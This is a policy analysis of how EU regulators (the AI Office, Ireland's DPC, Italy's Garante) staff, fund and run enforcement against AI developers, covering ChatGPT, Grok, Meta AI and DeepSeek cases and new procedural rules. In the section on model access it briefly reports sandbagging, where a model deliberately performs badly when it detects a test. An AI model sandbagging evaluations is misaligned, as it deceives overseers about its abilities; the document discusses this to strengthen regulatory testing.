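On these figures the AI Office has more than 30 times as many staff per firm as the DPC, but the DPC does not spread its staff evenly across firms. Ten companies accounted for most of the cross-border complaints it handled as lead authority, and it has three teams for large-scale inquiries and investigations. If a third of its staff worked on those ten companies, each would have about ten officials, twice as many as the AI Office's safety unit has for each developer in the table. The Digital Services Act team has a similar ratio,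 with about 11 staff per service.

The AI Office's ratio also overstates its capacity, because its staff have other duties. Data protection authorities began in 2018 with two decades of experience under an earlier EU privacy law. The AI Act had no such predecessor, and Herke Kranenborg of the Commission's legal service said at the conference where Dixon spoke that the Commission has to supply the guidance. In November 2026, for example, the Office published a draft template for assessing how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Digital Omnibus has since given the Office many AI systems to supervise as well.

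The small number of firms is still an advantage. An official who has followed one developer through several models can notice when a report omits something. Developers that signed the Code of Practice have accepted the same commitments, so officials can compare one company's tests with another's. DPC officials handle complaints about organisations as different as golf clubs and hospitals, and they learn little from one that helps with the other.

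The safety unit's workload grows with the number of models and risks, not just the number of firms. If eight developers each release three major models a year, and the unit wants to check each one for help with biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, it would have to do 96 assessments a year. That is about two and a half for every person in the unit, including managers and administrators. Some would be quick, because a new model may be barely more capable than the last. Others would need specialists to design an experiment, run the model thousands of times and work out whether it failed because it lacked an ability or because the testers prompted it badly.

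A shortage of staff is therefore likely to be less visible at the AI Office in Brussels than in Dublin, where it produces a backlog that anyone can count. AI Office officials short of time could accept a developer's own test results and close the file on schedule. In November 2026 an open letter from the think tank Pour Demain and other groups made the related argument that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

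### More staff, outside evaluators or a fee

Christoph reports that Pour Demain has also recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Voss wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. If all 72 people in those units counted towards Pour Demain's target, the Office would need 88 more. It would have to add about 20 a year until the end of 2030, roughly half the rate at which the whole Office grew between December 2024 and July 2026, so the target is attainable.

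Employing the 88 people would not be very expensive. The Digital Services Act team's whole budget comes to about €204,000 per employee, and at that rate 88 people would cost about €18 million a year. A single fine at the legal maximum on a company the size of Alphabet would be 500 times as much, although the Office could not simply keep the money.

One objection to the 2030 target is that it is too late. Developers release new models every few months, so a unit that reaches full strength in four years will have missed most of the models it was meant to check. Another objection is that the Office could meet the target without hiring the right people. If pay and procedure stay as they are, it may find it easier to recruit policy officers than engineers who have trained a large model, and would then still be unable to verify the developers' tests. A target for the number of technical staff would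 be better.

Outside evaluators could help sooner. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that in 2025 the AI Office prepared a six-lot, €9.08 million tender for technical help with monitoring compliance and assessing models' risks. Contractors can pay their engineers more than the Commission's pay scales allow, and the Office can hire a biologist for a single evaluation.

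Christoph considers the pool of qualified evaluators even thinner than the Office's own staff. Some of the best evaluators work with AI developers and may want to keep doing so, which gives them a reason not to antagonize those companies. The Office also needs staff of its own who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one, and contractors will take much of what they learn with them when they leave. TNW reported that in the months before August 2026, neither the Office nor its outside evaluators could easily get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. More evaluators would not have solved that problem, but the power to fine companies that refuse access may.

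A fee on the supervised companies would make the Office less dependent on the annual EU budget. The Digital Services Act already lets the Commission charge very large platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income. The AI Act has no equivalent. At €204,000 each, Pour Demain's 160 staff would cost about €33 million a year, or €1.1 million per provider if 30 companies paid equal shares. Equal shares would burden a small European developer far more than Google.

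Charging by profit, as the platform fee does, creates the opposite problem. A developer spending billions on a frontier model can need a great deal of supervision while making a loss. It would pay nothing, and profitable companies such as Google and Microsoft would pay for the supervision of their unprofitable rivals. A fee based on turnover or on the computing power used in training would better match the amount of supervision each developer needs.

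Companies would probably challenge the fee as well. Meta and TikTok both went to court over their fees under the Digital Services Act. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act, though the court let the fees stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. Legislators could avoid that error by writing the method into the AI Act itself, but they would have to reopen a law they have just spent months trimming.

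The strongest reason to doubt that a fee would help is that the AI Office has more trouble hiring specialists than raising money. Fee income would help most if the Commission could spend it on outside evaluations, or if legislators also let the Commission pay a few dozen engineers outside the normal salary scales. Without such changes, the AI Office could end up with money for staff it has not managed to hire, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission did in the years it underspent its budget.

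## ChatGPT in Italy and other data protection cases against AI developers

In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy (the Garante), issued an emergency order that led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for four weeks and change how it handled personal data. Most of what the Garante objected to was visible to anyone who visited OpenAI's website or used the chatbot, so it could act without evaluating the model. The Garante fined OpenAI a year and a half later, but a court in Rome has since annulled the fine.

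### The emergency order of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante learned of the leak from the press. On 30 March its president signed an order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

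The leak prompted the order, but the Garante's objections went well beyond it. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision in the case, there were four:

- OpenAI had not properly told people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, that it collected their data and what it did with it.
- It had no legal basis, such as consent, for training its models on that data.
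- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own minimum was 13.

OpenAI did not yet have a recognised establishment in the EU, so the one-stop-shop did not apply and each national authority could act on its own territory. Italy therefore did not need the urgency procedure that Norway used against Meta a few months later.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT there (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023). On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend its order on nine conditions, seven of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met those seven, and DW reported the same day that ChatGPT was available in Italy again.

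By then OpenAI had published an explanation of how it used personal data in training, and a form Europeans could use to object or ask for erasure. To justify training on users' data, it now relied on "legitimate interest" instead of its contract with them. The GDPR allows this if the company's interest outweighs the harm to the people concerned. OpenAI also required new users to enter a date of birth and turned away anyone under 13.

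The order achieved less where the remedy was technically difficult. The Garante had asked for a way to correct false statements about people. OpenAI replied that it was still researching the problem, and later said that when it could not correct an error, it would keep the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with an age verification system "within weeks", but users only had to give their date of birth, which a child can falsify. OpenAI did not choose a company to verify ages until September.

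### Nineteen months to a fine

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations in 2023, and in April the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate them. The task force's May 2024 report contained only "preliminary views". By March 2026 none of the other authorities had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

The Garante continued its own case. It sent OpenAI two sets of questions, in April and October 2023, and OpenAI took 45 days to answer each. The Garante brought formal charges on 26 January 2024, held a hearing in April and reached its decision on 2 November, which it announced on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, or 1.58% of the company's 2023 turnover, a larger share than Meta's record €1.2 billion fine took of Meta's turnover.

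The largest part, €9 million, was for the training, the missing information and the lack of age checks. Another €5.68 million was for mishandling the public information campaign that was one of the nine conditions. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought advertisements, but had not agreed the content with the Garante first. The remaining €320,000 was for not notifying the Garante of the leak, which OpenAI had reported to an authority that had no jurisdiction at the time.

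More than a third of the fine was therefore for disobeying the order about the publicity campaign. The campaign was a condition for restoring the service, and a regulator that lets a company reinterpret such a condition will find the next one harder to enforce, so the amount may be less disproportionate than it seems.

The Garante also examined whether OpenAI was at fault. Luxembourg later lost its fine on Amazon because it had not done the same. OpenAI said it was a small research organisation and had not expected ChatGPT to become so popular. The Garante answered that the law applies before a company starts to process data, whatever success it expects, and found gross negligence. OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

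### Why the court in Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI told the court that it had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. Ireland's DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment under the GDPR on 15 February 2024. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* says the company was created on that later date. If it was incorporated in March 2023, the Italian order cannot have caused OpenAI to create it.

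Ireland's data protection authority became OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024. The Garante sent it the matters the Garante considered ongoing, including the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, and kept the infringements it considered finished. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome rejected this division and annulled the Garante's whole decision, including the fine and the information campaign ordered with it. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

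The judge in Tribunale di Roma (2026) relied on the Board's 2019 opinion. Under that opinion, if a company acquires its main EU establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to the authority of that country, unless the first authority has already taken its final decision. The Garante argued that the Board had meant only ongoing infringements. The judge replied that the Board had written "mainly", not "only". She added that a court must settle who is competent before it looks at the merits, and that when an infringement ended is a question about the merits. Other authorities had already handed their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

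The Irish recognition came ten and a half months after the Garante's emergency order, but only 20 days after the Garante brought its charges. If the Garante had finished the case by then, this argument could not have defeated it.

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue that the judgment is unpersuasive because the court removed Italy's competence without showing that Ireland had any. A lead authority's competence comes from a company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT before it had an establishment in Ireland. Conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there may therefore fall outside the competence of every authority in Europe.

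No court has yet decided whether Ireland could punish that earlier conduct. The Board's opinion describes the lead authority as continuing the transferred case, which would make little sense if that authority could not decide the case. Unfortunately, even on that reading, the ruling lets a developer that expects a fine make a new authority take over by opening an office in another member state and having it recognised. The day after the judgment, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal.

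The AI Office can't lose a case about a model's safety in this way, because its competence does not depend on where the provider has an office.

### Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek

Ireland brought its first urgent case against an AI developer in August 2024, against X, which had been using the public posts of its European users to train the chatbot Grok since 7 May. The judge said that X seemed to accept that extra safeguards were necessary, but had introduced them only months later and not for all users at once.

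The DPC applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which lets it seek an order suspending processing when people's rights urgently need protection. No lead authority had taken such action before. Unlike the president of the Garante, the DPC had to persuade a judge. At the hearing on 8 August, X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed up to 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

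The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2024) announced that X had made the promise permanent on 4 September and that the court had struck out the case. The promise covered the posts from those three months, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). The settlement protected those posts, but the judge never had to decide whether training on them was lawful. The DPC opened an inquiry into the same practice in April 2025.

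The DPC intervened with Meta before training started. Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, but agreed to pause in June 2024 after intensive discussions with the DPC, without a formal order. The legal issue was whether Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Meta resumed its plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, steps to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on the model's output.

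The Cross-Border Data Forum says the revised plan "bore little resemblance" to the original. That seems too generous, because Meta went ahead with the training and people who objected still had to opt out. But without a lawsuit, the DPC did obtain almost a year's delay and several safeguards from a company that often takes it to court.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular in January 2025, responded very differently. When the Garante asked it for information on 28 January, the companies behind the service answered that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante barred them from processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so Italy could act alone, as it had with OpenAI.

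Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026. It kept the service out of the Italian market but did not make it comply with the GDPR. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so people in Italy could still run their own copies.

### When a model contains personal data

On the day the X case ended, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models and personal data because the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects related to the processing* (2024) fifteen weeks later, on 17 December.

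The first question was whether a finished model still contains personal data. A model is a very large set of numbers, and nobody can look up a name in it as in a database. Developers could therefore argue that the GDPR stops applying once training is over. The Board did not accept this as a general rule. In its view, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

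- that someone could extract the training data about a person from the model itself;
- that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

When an authority assesses whether a model is anonymous, it has to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data. If a user can get a model trained on old forum posts to reproduce a private person's home address, the model is not anonymous. The developer then needs a legal basis for running the model as well as for training it. A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to document why extraction is unlikely, for example with tests against known attacks.

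The Board also accepted that developers may rely on legitimate interest if they pass a three-step test. The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. The developer must need the data, meaning that it could not reach the same goal in a less intrusive way. And the interest must not be outweighed by the rights of the people whose data is used. This last step depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who posts on a public page might not know that a company will train a model on the post, even if they expect strangers to read it.

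The hardest question was what happens to a model that a developer has trained unlawfully. An authority can impose a fine, restrict the processing or order the developer to erase some of the data. It can go as far as ordering the erasure of the whole dataset or of the model, if that is proportionate, as summarised in Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024). Whether anyone may keep using the model depends on who runs it and what remains in it:

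| Situation after unlawful training | The Board's answer |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and its developer runs it | The authority decides case by case whether the earlier breach makes the use unlawful |
| The model still contains personal data, and another company runs it | That company should have checked how the developer obtained the data, more thoroughly if the use is risky |
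| The developer has made the model anonymous | The earlier breach should not affect later use of the model |

The last answer gives developers a good reason to remove personal data from their models. It also lets a developer that trained a model unlawfully keep that model, the most valuable result of the violation, although an authority can still fine it for the training. Much then depends on the evidence that the model is anonymous. A test can show that a known attack fails, but a better attack may succeed later. The AI Office will face the same difficulty when a developer reports that its testers could not get a model to help with a weapon.

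The opinion is not a binding decision against any company, but it may still influence courts. The court in Rome called the Board's 2019 opinion "soft law", yet relied largely on it to annul a €15 million fine.

### Fast measures and slow decisions

The four cases differ much less in the speed of the first measure than in what came afterwards.

| Case | First measure | How soon | Final decision by March 2026 |
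|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Emergency order | 10 days after the leak, four months after launch | Fine after 19 months, annulled 16 months later |
| Grok, Ireland | Promise to the High Court | Three months after X started using the posts | None |
| Meta AI, Ireland | Agreed pause | Before the training began | None |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Emergency order | Two days after the first questions | None |

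Urgent action meant that delay hurt the company. OpenAI kept its users and its money while it contested its fine, but every day under the emergency order kept it out of a market where it had 1.8 million monthly users. A company in that position wants to settle quickly. This supports the idea that the AI Office's power to restrict a model may influence developers more than its fines.

Three features of the ChatGPT case made quick success easier, and a dispute about a dangerous model might have none of them. First, the Garante could see most of the problems from outside, as the DPC could with WhatsApp's privacy policy. Second, OpenAI could comply by writing notices and adding forms. But a dangerous ability may be hard to remove, and the Garante's request for corrections shows how little an order achieves when the developer does not know how to carry it out. Third, OpenAI could meet most of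 the conditions without making ChatGPT worse for its customers.

The quick measures also left the law unclear. More than three years after ChatGPT's launch, no European court had decided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training it. Every other developer that collected data from the web needed that answer too. The AI Office could leave the AI Act's vaguer terms just as unsettled if it ended all its early disputes through informal dialogue.

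Interim measures under the AI Act can apply across the EU at once, while the Italian orders applied only in Italy. The cases from Italy and Ireland suggest that the AI Office should use such measures early when the evidence is clear, and keep working towards a final decision even after the company concedes.

### Two regulators for one model

Article 2(7) of the AI Act says the Act does not affect the GDPR, so a data protection authority can still act on a model that the AI Office supervises. For OpenAI, Google, Meta and X, that authority is usually Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

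The AI Office's and the DPC's work is most likely to overlap on training data. The public training summary that the AI Act requires could give the DPC a reason to ask about the legal basis for using any personal data in the training set. Both regulators also deal with security. If thieves copied the weights of a model with systemic risk, and those weights still contained personal data, the AI Office could ask whether the developer had adequately protected the model, and the DPC could ask whether it had adequately protected the data.

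The AI Office and a data protection authority could also disagree about the same practice. To catch someone using a model to plan an attack, a developer may store conversations for months and search them for warning signs. The AI Office might see this as a sensible way to reduce a systemic risk, while a data protection authority might see it as mass surveillance of users who have done nothing wrong. Both concerns are legitimate, and neither the AI Act nor the GDPR ranks one above the other.

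Remedies can also conflict. A data protection authority could order the erasure of a model under Opinion 28/2024 even if the AI Office considers it safe, and the AI Office could seek the withdrawal of a model that breaks no privacy rule.

The law only loosely coordinates the AI Office with data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends the European AI Board as an observer, but no procedure like Article 60 of the GDPR obliges the AI Office and a data protection authority to agree on a decision about a model. The closest guidance is a 2023 Court of Justice ruling in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The court held that a competition authority may consider whether a company has broken the GDPR, but must cooperate sincerely with the data protection authorities and may not contradict a decision they have already taken.

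If the same principle applies to the AI Office, the Office would have to consult the DPC before basing a decision on its own reading of privacy law. That would prevent open contradictions about what the GDPR means, but it would not settle the dispute about stored conversations, because each regulator could be right about its own law.

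## New procedural rules for privacy cases and for AI models

The EU has recently written new procedural rules for both privacy cases and AI models. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 sets common steps and time limits for cross-border cases under the GDPR and applies from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025). Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 governs the AI Office's evaluations of models and its proceedings for fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*), eight days after the Office gained the power to fine providers. Legislators gave data protection authorities a deadline for their draft decisions, but the Commission, which wrote the AI Office's rules itself, set no deadline for finishing a case.

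### Common rules for complaints

Data protection authorities have so far followed national procedures, which differ on basic matters such as when to hear the parties. noyb's *EU pledged to improve GDPR cooperation* claims that even a simple dispute over someone's access to their own data can take five years or more.

*Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets one test for whether an authority must accept a complaint. The woman in Vienna would have to give her name and contact details, help the authority identify the social network and describe the alleged infringement. The Austrian authority would have two weeks to reject an incomplete complaint and six weeks to send a complete one to Ireland's DPC, which could not reconsider whether it was admissible. The DPC would have six weeks to confirm that it was the lead authority or, if other authorities disagreed, to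 refer the question to the European Data Protection Board. Every complaint must end in a decision that the complainant can challenge in court.

If the complaint is about an individual right, such as erasure, either authority can close it by early resolution. The authority needs evidence that the company has ended the infringement, and it must give the complainant four weeks to object, after which it treats silence as acceptance. Ireland closes most complaints through similar settlements. Early resolution does not cover complaints about the legal basis of a company's advertising, and the lead authority can still investigate a company that keeps ignoring requests.

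Routine cases can go through simple cooperation, which spares the lead authority several rounds of consultation. The scope of the case must be clear, and the authorities must be able to answer the legal questions without much further discussion, for example from earlier decisions. If another authority objects within two weeks, the full procedure applies. Under simple cooperation, the lead authority has 12 months to submit a draft decision, plus up to two more months if national law requires additional proceedings. A case that affects many people in several countries does not normally qualify, so most big disputes with Meta or Google will follow the full procedure.

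### Fifteen months to a draft decision

In the full procedure, the lead authority has three months to send the other authorities a summary of the facts, the legal provisions at issue and, where it can, the measures it is considering. They have four weeks to comment. Later, the lead authority writes preliminary findings. The other authorities again have four weeks to comment, and the company has three to six weeks.

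This early consultation is meant to prevent a problem from the WhatsApp case, where the Board could not rule on some objections because the DPC had investigated only transparency. Under the new law, if authorities disagree about the scope of a complaint-based case, the lead authority must ask the Board to settle the dispute before the investigation goes further. But the law does not require this for inquiries that a lead authority opens on its own initiative, as the DPC did with WhatsApp.

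The lead authority must submit its draft decision within 15 months of confirming its competence. It can extend this limit once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex. Other authorities may object to the extension, but the lead authority only has to take their objections into account. The 15 months cover only the draft sent to the other authorities, before the company receives any fine or order.

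Other limits apply to the later steps:

- If no authority objects to the draft within four weeks, the lead authority has one month to adopt the final decision.
- If an authority objects, the lead authority has three months to revise the draft or refer the dispute to the Board.
- The Board has four weeks to check whether the objections are admissible. Its existing period of one to two and a half months starts only after that, and it can pause the period for up to two weeks to hear the company.
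- The lead authority then has one month to adopt the final decision.

Even if the lead authority never revises its draft, these limits together allow a disputed case to last almost 36 months before the final decision, compared with 32 months for the WhatsApp inquiry.

When an authority opens an inquiry itself, as in the WhatsApp case, it is unclear when the 15 months begin. They run from the day the lead authority confirms its competence, but the regulation describes that step only as a response to a complaint, and these inquiries don't start with one. Counting from the opening of the inquiry would be the natural solution, but a court may have to confirm it.

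The new procedure applies only to complaints lodged and inquiries opened after 2 April 2027, so it sets no deadline for the DPC's 2025 inquiry into Grok. If someone complained in April 2027 and the authorities used all the time allowed, the draft decision would be due around September 2028, or September 2029 with an extension.

### When an authority misses the limit

A late draft decision is still valid, and so is the final decision that follows. A company therefore can't escape a fine by showing that the investigation took too long. The rule is sensible because companies could otherwise gain by causing delays.

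The GDPR already lets complainants sue an authority that fails to handle their complaint, and judges must now consider whether the authority met its time limits. But complainants have to sue in the authority's own country, so the woman in Vienna would need an Irish lawyer to sue over a delay in Dublin.

Other authorities have a more practical remedy. When the lead authority extends the 15-month deadline, a concerned authority can warn it that people's rights need protection. If the lead authority then misses the extended deadline, the concerned authority can impose provisional measures in its own country without having to prove urgency. The Board could still refuse to extend those measures to the rest of Europe, as it did when Hamburg acted against Facebook. Read literally, the rule would not apply if the lead authority overran the first 15 months without formally extending the deadline.

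The Board must also publish the average case length each year. These figures might embarrass a slow authority more effectively than a lawsuit would, and they would be better evidence than the competing statistics from ICCL and the DPC.

### Critics and defenders of the Procedural Regulation

*A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomes the deadline and the duty to decide every case but argues that the law leaves too much discretion to lead authorities. They can withhold documents as confidential, change the scope of a complaint or settle early, possibly without hearing the person affected. EDRi had wanted a joint case file open to everyone involved.

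EDRi is right about the electronic file that the law creates for each case, since companies and complainants have no direct access to it. EDRi's fear about early settlement is less convincing, because a complainant can stop an early resolution by objecting in time. EDRi also gives the deadline for regular procedures as 12 months, but the adopted law allows 15 and applies the 12-month limit only to simple cooperation.

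Markéta Gregorová, who negotiated the law for the European Parliament, said in Greens/EFA's *GDPR* that authorities would have to resolve straightforward cases within 12 months and complex ones within 15, except in exceptional circumstances. "Never ending cases against Big Tech are now a thing of the past," she added. Her claim is far too strong, because the limits apply to the draft decision, and more than 61 of the 86 months in the WhatsApp case came after the draft.

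Max Schrems told Euronews that the deadlines were a benefit but that the law as a whole would mean less enforcement and much more work for authorities, as Kroet reported. The law does add work, because a lead authority now has to write a summary, preliminary findings and a draft decision, and consult its peers about all three. These steps will help if they bring out disagreements earlier, but they will waste time if the same authorities repeat their objections at the end.

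### Access to models and the people who test them

The AI Office may have to find its evidence inside a model, so its rules begin with access.

To obtain access to a model, the European Commission must adopt a decision that specifies what the provider has to make available and by when. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the decision can require as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. Evaluators may inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. The Commission can also set minimum speeds so that the connection is fast enough for thousands of tests.

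The Commission consulted the public on a draft in spring 2026, and industry groups objected strongly to these powers. BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to drop access to weights from the draft altogether. Anyone who holds the weights can adapt the model for other purposes, and BSA warned that less trustworthy governments might demand the same access. It also pointed out that the Code of Practice lets evaluators work through an interface, on the developer's premises or on secure hardware.

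Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argued that an interface is not enough, because a model may deliberately perform badly when it detects a test, which is known as sandbagging. The evaluation organisation METR warned that its setup for testing OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

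BSA's concern about theft is reasonable, but it mainly supports examining weights on the developer's own machines, not excluding them from every evaluation. The final regulation keeps the access to weights and requires only that access be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". BSA had wanted a stricter test that let the Commission demand only what was necessary and proportionate. Uuk also asked for access to versions of a model without its safety measures, which show what the model could do if someone removed those measures. The regulation does not mention such versions, though they could count as elements "necessary" for the evaluation.

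Respondents disagreed about the power to switch off the provider's logs. Uuk supported it because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt its model to them. The Actuarial Association of Europe, whose members rely on these models and generally favour scrutiny of them, objected in its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) that without a record of the tests, the Commission would find it harder to justify action against a provider. The final text allows the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The Commission could meet the actuaries' concern by keeping its own log.

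The Commission can find outside evaluators through an open call or public procurement, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It must consider evaluators' contracts with AI providers from at least the previous 12 months, but a contract does not automatically disqualify them. Uuk wanted the Commission to automatically exclude people with recent conflicts of interest starting in August 2028, after a transition period in which they could move straight from a developer to an evaluation. Excluding these people now would leave very few qualified candidates. The trade association CCIA Europe (2026) objected to using the panel because the experts who raise an alert about a model could then be hired to test it. The Commission can avoid that conflict by choosing a member who did not work on the alert. A provider may raise concerns about an evaluator's independence or expertise but cannot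 veto the appointment.

### Interim measures before a case opens

CCIA Europe argued that the Commission's power to order interim measures, such as keeping an apparently dangerous model off the market, is unlawful. It said the AI Act and EU product law provide for such orders only against AI systems, not models. An implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but can't add new powers. The argument has some force because the two articles on which the Commission based the regulation authorise rules on evaluations and on proceedings for fines, not on banning models. The Commission could reply that it needs a way to prevent serious harm while it prepares a case. If it blocked a model, the developer would almost certainly ask the EU courts to decide whether the power is lawful.

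The regulation also allows interim measures only "before opening proceedings". Uuk asked the Commission to extend the power to later stages, because dangerous facts may emerge during an investigation, but the final text keeps the restriction. After opening a case, the Commission can still use Article 93 of the AI Act to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider for refusing. It is less clear that the Commission could fine a provider specifically for disobeying an interim order, because Article 101 does not list such orders.

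Interim measures are therefore a less secure power than the Italian orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which rested directly on the GDPR.

### The provider's defence

The draft regulation gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission settled on a minimum of 21 days, which it can extend on request. The reply may run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or 235,000 characters in total, about the length of a short book. Supporting evidence does not count towards the limit.

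A provider can see the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. Its own staff get the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file, but they may not tell the provider what they learn from the confidential parts. These restrictions protect rivals and customers who have supplied evidence, but they make the defence harder if only the provider's own engineers fully understand a disputed training method.

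BSA wanted an oral hearing and an independent official to settle procedural disputes, both of which are standard in the Commission's competition cases. The regulation provides for neither. Leaving them out may save a few weeks, but a provider that loses its case will probably argue in court that it could not defend itself properly.

The Commission can easily extend its five-year limit for imposing a fine. Suppose a developer gives a false answer on 1 March 2027. If the Commission does nothing, its power to fine the developer for that answer expires in March 2032. If it sends a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue in February 2032, the five years start again. The final limit is March 2037, ten years after the false answer, plus any time the EU courts spend considering the Commission's decision. CCIA Europe wanted each investigative step to pause the clock instead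 of restarting it. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

A fine is no longer possible once these periods expire. They put almost no pressure on the Commission to finish an investigation, since it can restart the first period with a letter. Otherwise, the Commission has only the general duty of EU institutions to handle matters within a reasonable time.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider supplied misleading information or broke its commitments, or if the risks from the model have changed significantly. The actuaries objected that the risks may change for reasons unrelated to the provider's conduct, and suggested a time limit on reopening cases. But users can discover a dangerous ability years after a model's release, and a fixed limit could prevent the AI Office from acting on that discovery.

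### Who else gets a hearing

The only complainants with a right to comment before the Commission closes a case about a model are downstream providers whose complaints led to the proceedings. Under these rules, they have no such right if the Commission never opens proceedings, and researchers, campaign groups and members of the public never have it. Under the Procedural Regulation, by contrast, a person who complains about a social network can comment on the preliminary findings and again if the authority intends to reject the complaint.

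CCIA Europe opposed even the downstream provider's right. Uuk proposed letting civil society groups and independent researchers submit evidence, and requiring the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations. The final regulation includes neither proposal.

He also asked for a rule that would keep complainants' identities secret. A small company that builds its product on a large developer's model may fear that complaining would lead to losing access or paying more for it. The regulation protects business secrets and "other confidential information", which might include a complainant's name but does not explicitly cover it. Few companies are likely to rely on that wording to accuse a developer their whole product depends on.

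### The WhatsApp case under the new rules

The table applies both laws to the stages of the WhatsApp case. The GDPR column assumes that the 15 months would have started when the DPC opened its inquiry.

| Stage | WhatsApp, months | New GDPR limit | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation, drafting and hearing the company | 24.5 | 15 months, or 27 if extended | No limit |
| Objections and attempted compromise | 5.3 | About 4 months | Skipped |
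| Dispute before the Board | 1.8 | Up to about 4 months | Skipped |
| Adopting the final decision after the Board's ruling | 0.8 | 1 month | Skipped |
| Courts | 53.7, and continuing | No limit | No limit, but no separate dispute over a Board decision |

The DPC took nine and a half months longer than the new basic limit, but it would have finished two and a half months before the deadline with a full extension. Whether the Procedural Regulation would have sped up the case therefore depends on how often authorities use the extension, and a first large case against Facebook's owner would have been an obvious candidate for one.

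The new law might have saved about a month during the objections, but it could also have lengthened the dispute before the Board by adding a separate four-week period for checking objections, which did not exist at the time. The Board's members received the complete WhatsApp file 11 days after the referral.

The AI Office skips the nearly eight months of cooperation and can also shorten the hearing. It has to invite comments only once, on its preliminary findings, so if it allowed the minimum of 21 days, it would save about 99 of the 120 days that WhatsApp spent answering the DPC. It would save less if it granted extensions or if the provider contested its requests for access.

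That leaves more than 20 months of investigation and drafting, and nothing in the implementing regulation makes the AI Office faster at this work than the DPC was. Court proceedings have no time limit either.

### Should the AI Office have a deadline?

None of the four consultation responses discussed here, from BSA, CCIA Europe, Uuk and the actuaries, asked for a deadline for the whole case. The industry groups wanted more procedural protection and tighter limitation periods. Uuk wanted evaluations to last as long as the model's complexity required.

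Some evidence suggests that deadlines speed up decisions. According to noyb, data protection authorities reported an average of about eight months for a decision, but about four and a half months in countries that already had a deadline. The comparison is weak because those countries may also have simpler procedures or easier cases, and because most complaints are far simpler than an investigation of a frontier model. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted limits of three and nine months for GDPR cases, while national governments reportedly proposed up to 33 months.

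A deadline would also be useful because a developer will probably have released several newer models by the end of a two-year investigation. It would partly make up for the lack of pressure on the AI Office from other regulators and complainants.

Providers also have an interest in a deadline. CCIA Europe and the actuaries both complained that the power to reopen cases leaves companies in legal uncertainty. An investigation that stays open for years does the same, yet neither asked for a time limit on investigations. Perhaps the industry expects to gain more from slow enforcement than it loses from uncertainty.

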